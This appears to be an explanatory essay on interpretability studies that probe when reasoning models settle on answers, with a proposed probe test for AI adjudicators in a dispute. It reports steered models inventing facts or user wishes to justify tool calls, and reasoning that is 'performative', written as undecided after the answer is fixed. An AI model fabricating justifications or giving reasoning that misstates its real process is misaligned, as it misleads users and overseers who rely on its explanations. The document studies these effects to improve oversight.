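In models trained to reason, a choice can sometimes be detected before the reasoning starts. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied how two of these models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, choose between calling a software tool and answering without one. On two benchmarks, probes predicted the choice with an AUC above 0.9 before the model had written any reasoning.

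The AUC then fell, about 5% of the way into the reasoning, before recovering to nearly 1 by the end. In more than 80% of cases, the probe decoded the same choice at the start and at the end. Most early choices therefore stayed the same, but the reasoning may have changed some of the rest.

Steering at full strength flipped 11% to 79% of the choices, depending on the model, the benchmark and the direction of steering. In one example, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark" when the only available tool set the volume. The model explained that it could not play music, but when steered, it reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100.

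On one benchmark, steering Qwen3-4B towards calling a tool succeeded in 62 of 100 cases. Two grading models agreed on how to describe 58 of them. In 53, the steered model invented facts, settings or user wishes to justify the call. In the other five, it noted a reason not to call the tool but dismissed it.

The high AUC alone is weak evidence that the model had already decided. The prompt determines whether any tool suits the request, and some prompts may offer no tools at all, so a probe could predict the choice from the prompt even if the model had not yet made it. The steering results are better evidence, especially because a direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped none of the choices.

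### When the answer settles

Probes can also follow an answer through the reasoning. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, did this for two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, on multiple-choice questions. They compared three ways of finding the coming answer partway through:

- a probe that combines activations from all the text so far
- cutting the reasoning short and making the model answer at once
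- asking another model to read the reasoning and report any answer it had reached

On MMLU, a general knowledge test, the probe and the forced answer were accurate almost from the start, long before the reader could find an answer in the text. In 215 of 522 responses from DeepSeek-R1, the probe was at least 90% confident at the beginning and stayed that way. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy started low and all three methods improved together. For DeepSeek-R1, the gap between how fast the probe and the reader improved was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA. The two tests differed less for GPT-OSS, with a gap of 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA.

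Boppana and colleagues call reasoning performative if the model keeps writing as though undecided when a probe can already read its answer. They also found that the signs of doubt in the text were not all performative. Reconsiderations, sudden realisations and backtracking were about twice as common per step in responses where the probe's confidence was not consistently high.

An early answer in an easy dispute is therefore unremarkable. If the homeowner produces a valid settlement and the builder has no reply, any competent judge will see the result at once. It would be more worrying if the verdict could be read just as easily at the start of a case that divides judges.

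In *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured when a model settled on its answer, without using a trained probe. At each point in the response, they calculated δ, the log-odds of the model continuing with "yes" rather than "no". They counted the answer as settled once δ favoured the eventual answer by at least 2, a probability of about 0.88, and did not switch sides again before the answer appeared. In one task, a small model, Qwen3-4B, had to say whether the sum of four numbers was even, ending its response with a verdict. On average, the verdict appeared after 43 tokens and had settled 17 tokens earlier. In a harder comparison task, it settled 31 tokens before it appeared.

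This signal follows the answer the model is going to give, whether or not that answer is right. In the comparison task, the model was right 84% of the time, but δ just before the answer always matched what the model then wrote. Pushing δ up or down did not reliably change the written answer, so δ is more useful for showing when the model settles on an answer than for explaining why. *Cited but Not Consulted* tracked verdicts in a similar way after each sentence of legal reasoning.

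A model can also lean towards one answer early and then give another. In *Committed Before Reasoning*, Jo (2026) asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there, but the model recommended walking in 194 of 210 runs. Jo then used a second model, trained to answer questions about activations, to look for the answer just before Qwen3-8B gave it. The second model reported "walk" in 10 of 16 runs that ended with walking and in 5 of 6 that ended with driving. On unrelated material, it reported "walk" only 17% of the time.

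The sample is tiny, and the results depended on how the question was worded. When the activations came from the answer itself, asking "Is the model going to say walk or drive?" found the answer in 11 of 16 runs, while asking what answer the model was going to give found it in two. Still, the driving runs are a reason not to treat every early reading as a final decision.

### The next word or the final answer

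*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, November 2026) raises the main objection to all this work. A model comparing several candidates has to write their names, and just before it writes a name, its activations must contain whatever it needs to produce that name. A probe that seems to have found the model's decision may therefore have found only the next word the model will write.

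To separate the two, Han and colleagues used logic puzzles with several possible answers. Qwen3.5-4B solved 98.7% of them by reasoning in writing. The researchers took cases where the model named a wrong candidate before naming the right one. At the token just before the first wrong name, they trained one probe to predict the next name and another, of the same design, to predict the final answer.

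| Model | Next name | Chance level | Final answer | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | .966 | .234 | .221 | .186 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | .867 | .244 | .240 | .192 |

The figures are shares of correct predictions. The chance levels differ because the next name is always a wrong candidate, so there is one fewer option for it than for the final answer. In both models, the probe could predict the next name very well but could hardly predict the final answer.

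The final answer did become readable just before the model wrote it. The probe was right 18% of the time sixteen tokens before Qwen3.5-4B first named the answer in its conclusion, 39% of the time four tokens before, and 86% of the time one token before. Someone who looked only at the last figure might report that the answer was already settled.

Han and colleagues checked whether the probe was too weak to find the answer earlier by adding a representation of the right answer to the activations. When they added it at a tenth of full strength, the probe's accuracy rose from .221 to about .32, so the probe could detect a faint signal of that kind. But the model might store its answer in some other form, or even more faintly.

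In a further experiment, the researchers replaced all the activations in one layer just before one name with those from just before another. The model then wrote the other name 70% of the time. Its final answer changed in 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% when they left the activations alone. They describe the experiment as exploratory, and it is unsurprising that such a swap affected the next word.

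The result did not hold when Han and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on MMLU questions with a probe that combined all the text so far, like the one in *Reasoning Theater*. At points where the next option letter differed from the final one, the final answer was much easier to read. The probe beat a constant guess by 63 percentage points for the final answer and by 23 for the next letter. Even before the model had written any option letter, the probe for the final answer was 40 points ahead.

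Nobody knows why the order reversed. The model, the task, the probe and the positions all changed at once, and an attempt at a matched comparison did not work because some of the probes failed to train. The type of probe could partly explain the reversal, since Boppana and colleagues found that probes reading a single token performed near chance at arbitrary points in the reasoning.

The objection is weaker for probes that read the model before it starts to reason, because the next word at that point is unlikely to be the answer. It is strongest for probes that read the model while it writes. A legal decision names both parties and both outcomes repeatedly, so a probe that seems to detect the verdict may only be detecting the next word. For example, the word after "The" is "homeowner" in both "The homeowner argues" and "The homeowner wins".

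### What else a probe might be reading

Han and colleagues' objection applies more widely, because a probe will use anything in the activations that predicts its target. Mukherjee and Sitaram trained probes to predict which of two answers people preferred, on a benchmark where the better-looking answer is the worse one. The probes were right 84.6% of the time, while the verdicts of the 50 judges whose activations they used were right 45.6% of the time. But always choosing the shorter answer would have been right 79.9% of the time. Removing the influence of length, position and other surface features left a real but much smaller signal, with the probes scoring 68.6%, compared with 50.7% when trained on shuffled labels.

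Tone can mislead a probe too. In *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025) used a probe to estimate, after each turn of a conversation, whether one person had persuaded the other to donate to charity. In one example, the estimate fell sharply when the listener refused, then rose again at the end when the two exchanged pleasantries such as "Have a nice day!"

Similar activations may also just reflect the agent having read similar material. *When Agents Commit Too Soon* (2026) found that an AI agent tended to behave more consistently across runs when its activations were more alike (similarity had a correlation of −0.35 with variation between runs). But overlap in the material the agent had retrieved predicted consistency better, with a correlation of −0.63.

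For an adjudicator, a tester would need at least these checks:

| What may explain the result | Check |
|---|---|
| The model is about to name a party | Train a second probe at the same token to predict the next party named |
| One submission is longer, politer or comes first | Balance these features, and test on cases where the favoured feature belongs to the loser |
| The file itself makes the result predictable | Train a classifier on the text alone and see whether the probe does better |
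| The probe reads the right answer, not the model's | Test it on cases that the model decides wrongly |
| The probe has memorised its examples | Shuffle the verdicts and retrain, and test only on disputes that it has never seen |
| The probe finds nothing because it is too weak | Add a known signal and see whether the probe detects it |

Han and colleagues applied the fourth check to Qwen3-8B. On 102 questions that the model answered wrongly, their probe's output matched the model's answer 80% of the time and the correct answer 12% of the time, so the probe was tracking the model's answer rather than the correct one.

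### A proposal for reading the verdict between submissions

No published study appears to have predicted a model's verdict after one party's submission and again after the other's. The closest is *Hidden Commitment* (2026), which gave models two documents supporting different answers and tried to identify which one the model would rely on. A probe on a Qwen model did this with an AUC of 0.994, and it still identified the chosen document when the researchers reversed the order. But the signal was clear only as the model formed its answer, and was much weaker at the end of the prompt, where a tester would most want to measure it. The documents also gave rival answers rather than arguments that responded to each other.

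The following is therefore a proposal:

1. Collect several hundred disputes and prepare each in both orders. End every submission with the same neutral line.
2. Run the model on every file and record which party wins.
3. Save the activations at the neutral line after the first submission, and again after the second.
4. Train a separate probe for each of these points on some of the disputes, and test it on the others.
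5. Compare the readings between the two points and between the two orders.

The neutral line gives the probe the same words to read in every file, but the heading that follows still differs. It names the homeowner when the builder's submission comes first, and the builder when the order is reversed. If the model favours whoever comes first, a probe could predict the verdict just by detecting which heading comes next. The tester should therefore check that the probe works within each order separately.

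Swapping the submissions also exposes position bias. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), the same piece of evidence changed four models' stated beliefs more when it came first.

The table shows invented readings for version 2 of the builder's case, where the settlement covered the extension and the homeowner should win. Each figure is the probe's estimate of how likely the model is to order payment.

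| Model | Builder first: after one side | Builder first: after both | Homeowner first: after one side | Homeowner first: after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighs both sides | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Keeps its first view | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Follows the latest side | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Ignores the homeowner | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

All four models favour the builder after reading only the builder's submission, so their leanings at that point don't show which one is the good adjudicator. A tester can identify it by comparing how each model's leaning changes after the second submission, as long as the tester looks at both orders of submission.

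A stricter version uses two files for each dispute, one in which the homeowner has a complete defence and one in which the defence is hopeless. The builder's submission comes first and is the same in both files, so the model's activations at the end of it are also the same. If the verdict always changes between the two files, a probe at that point must have an AUC of exactly 0.5, however strong the model's first impression was. An AUC well above 0.5 would mean that many verdicts did not change with the defence and could be predicted from the builder's submission.

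A tester could count those unchanged verdicts without a probe, but the probe may help explain them. Suppose the reading drops from 0.80 to 0.20 when the model reads the genuine settlement, then climbs back while the model writes, and the model orders payment. The defence seems to have affected the model at first, but the effect faded before the verdict. If the reading never moves, the defence may have had no effect. The two faults could need different remedies.

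Asking for an interim judgment can change the final one, a problem that a probe also avoids. Another way to avoid it is to copy the conversation after the first submission, ask in the copy whether the homeowner must pay, record the probabilities of "yes" and "no", and discard the copy. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) used separate requests like this after each turn of a debate. The researchers stress that they measured the model's next answer in a given context, not an internal belief. Asking the question may create a view the model would not otherwise have formed.

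### Finding cases that are likely to flip

Probes have already proved useful for a more modest purpose with LLM judges. In *Will the Judge Flip?*, Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026) tried to predict from a single run whether reversing the order of two texts would change the verdict. They read the activations of four small judges just before each verdict, on 534 pairs of chatbot answers. The AUC ranged from 0.62 to 0.85, which was 0.06 to 0.11 higher than for a prediction based on the judge's stated confidence, its verdict and the probabilities behind it, and the lengths of the texts.

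Rerunning 100 of the pairs in the same order changed no verdicts, while reversing the order changed 19 to 47, depending on the judge. The probes were therefore predicting a real effect of order. They also worked on a second benchmark without retraining. A tester with thousands of disputes could use such a probe to choose which ones to test first in both orders. But with an AUC of 0.85 at best, it would miss some flips, so a low score doesn't justify skipping the order test in an important case.

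### Access to the model

Reading or changing activations requires access to the model's weights, the learned numbers that define it. Anyone can download the weights of an open model, but most companies with leading models keep theirs private. Their ordinary customers can send the model a dispute and read its decision, but cannot train a probe on it.

The copied-conversation method needs less access because it uses only the probabilities of possible answers, which only some services provide. If a model writes its reasons before its verdict, the tester has to collect the probabilities before the reasoning starts. Xu found that by the time such a judge reaches its verdict, the probabilities only repeat what it has already written.

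Testing an open model in place of a private one is risky because results can differ between models and set-ups. Steering worked on the small models in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* but had almost no effect on GPT-OSS 20B. The next word was easier to read than the final answer in one of Han and colleagues' set-ups but not in another. A court that wanted this kind of evidence about a private model would need the company to run the test or let an independent tester run it.
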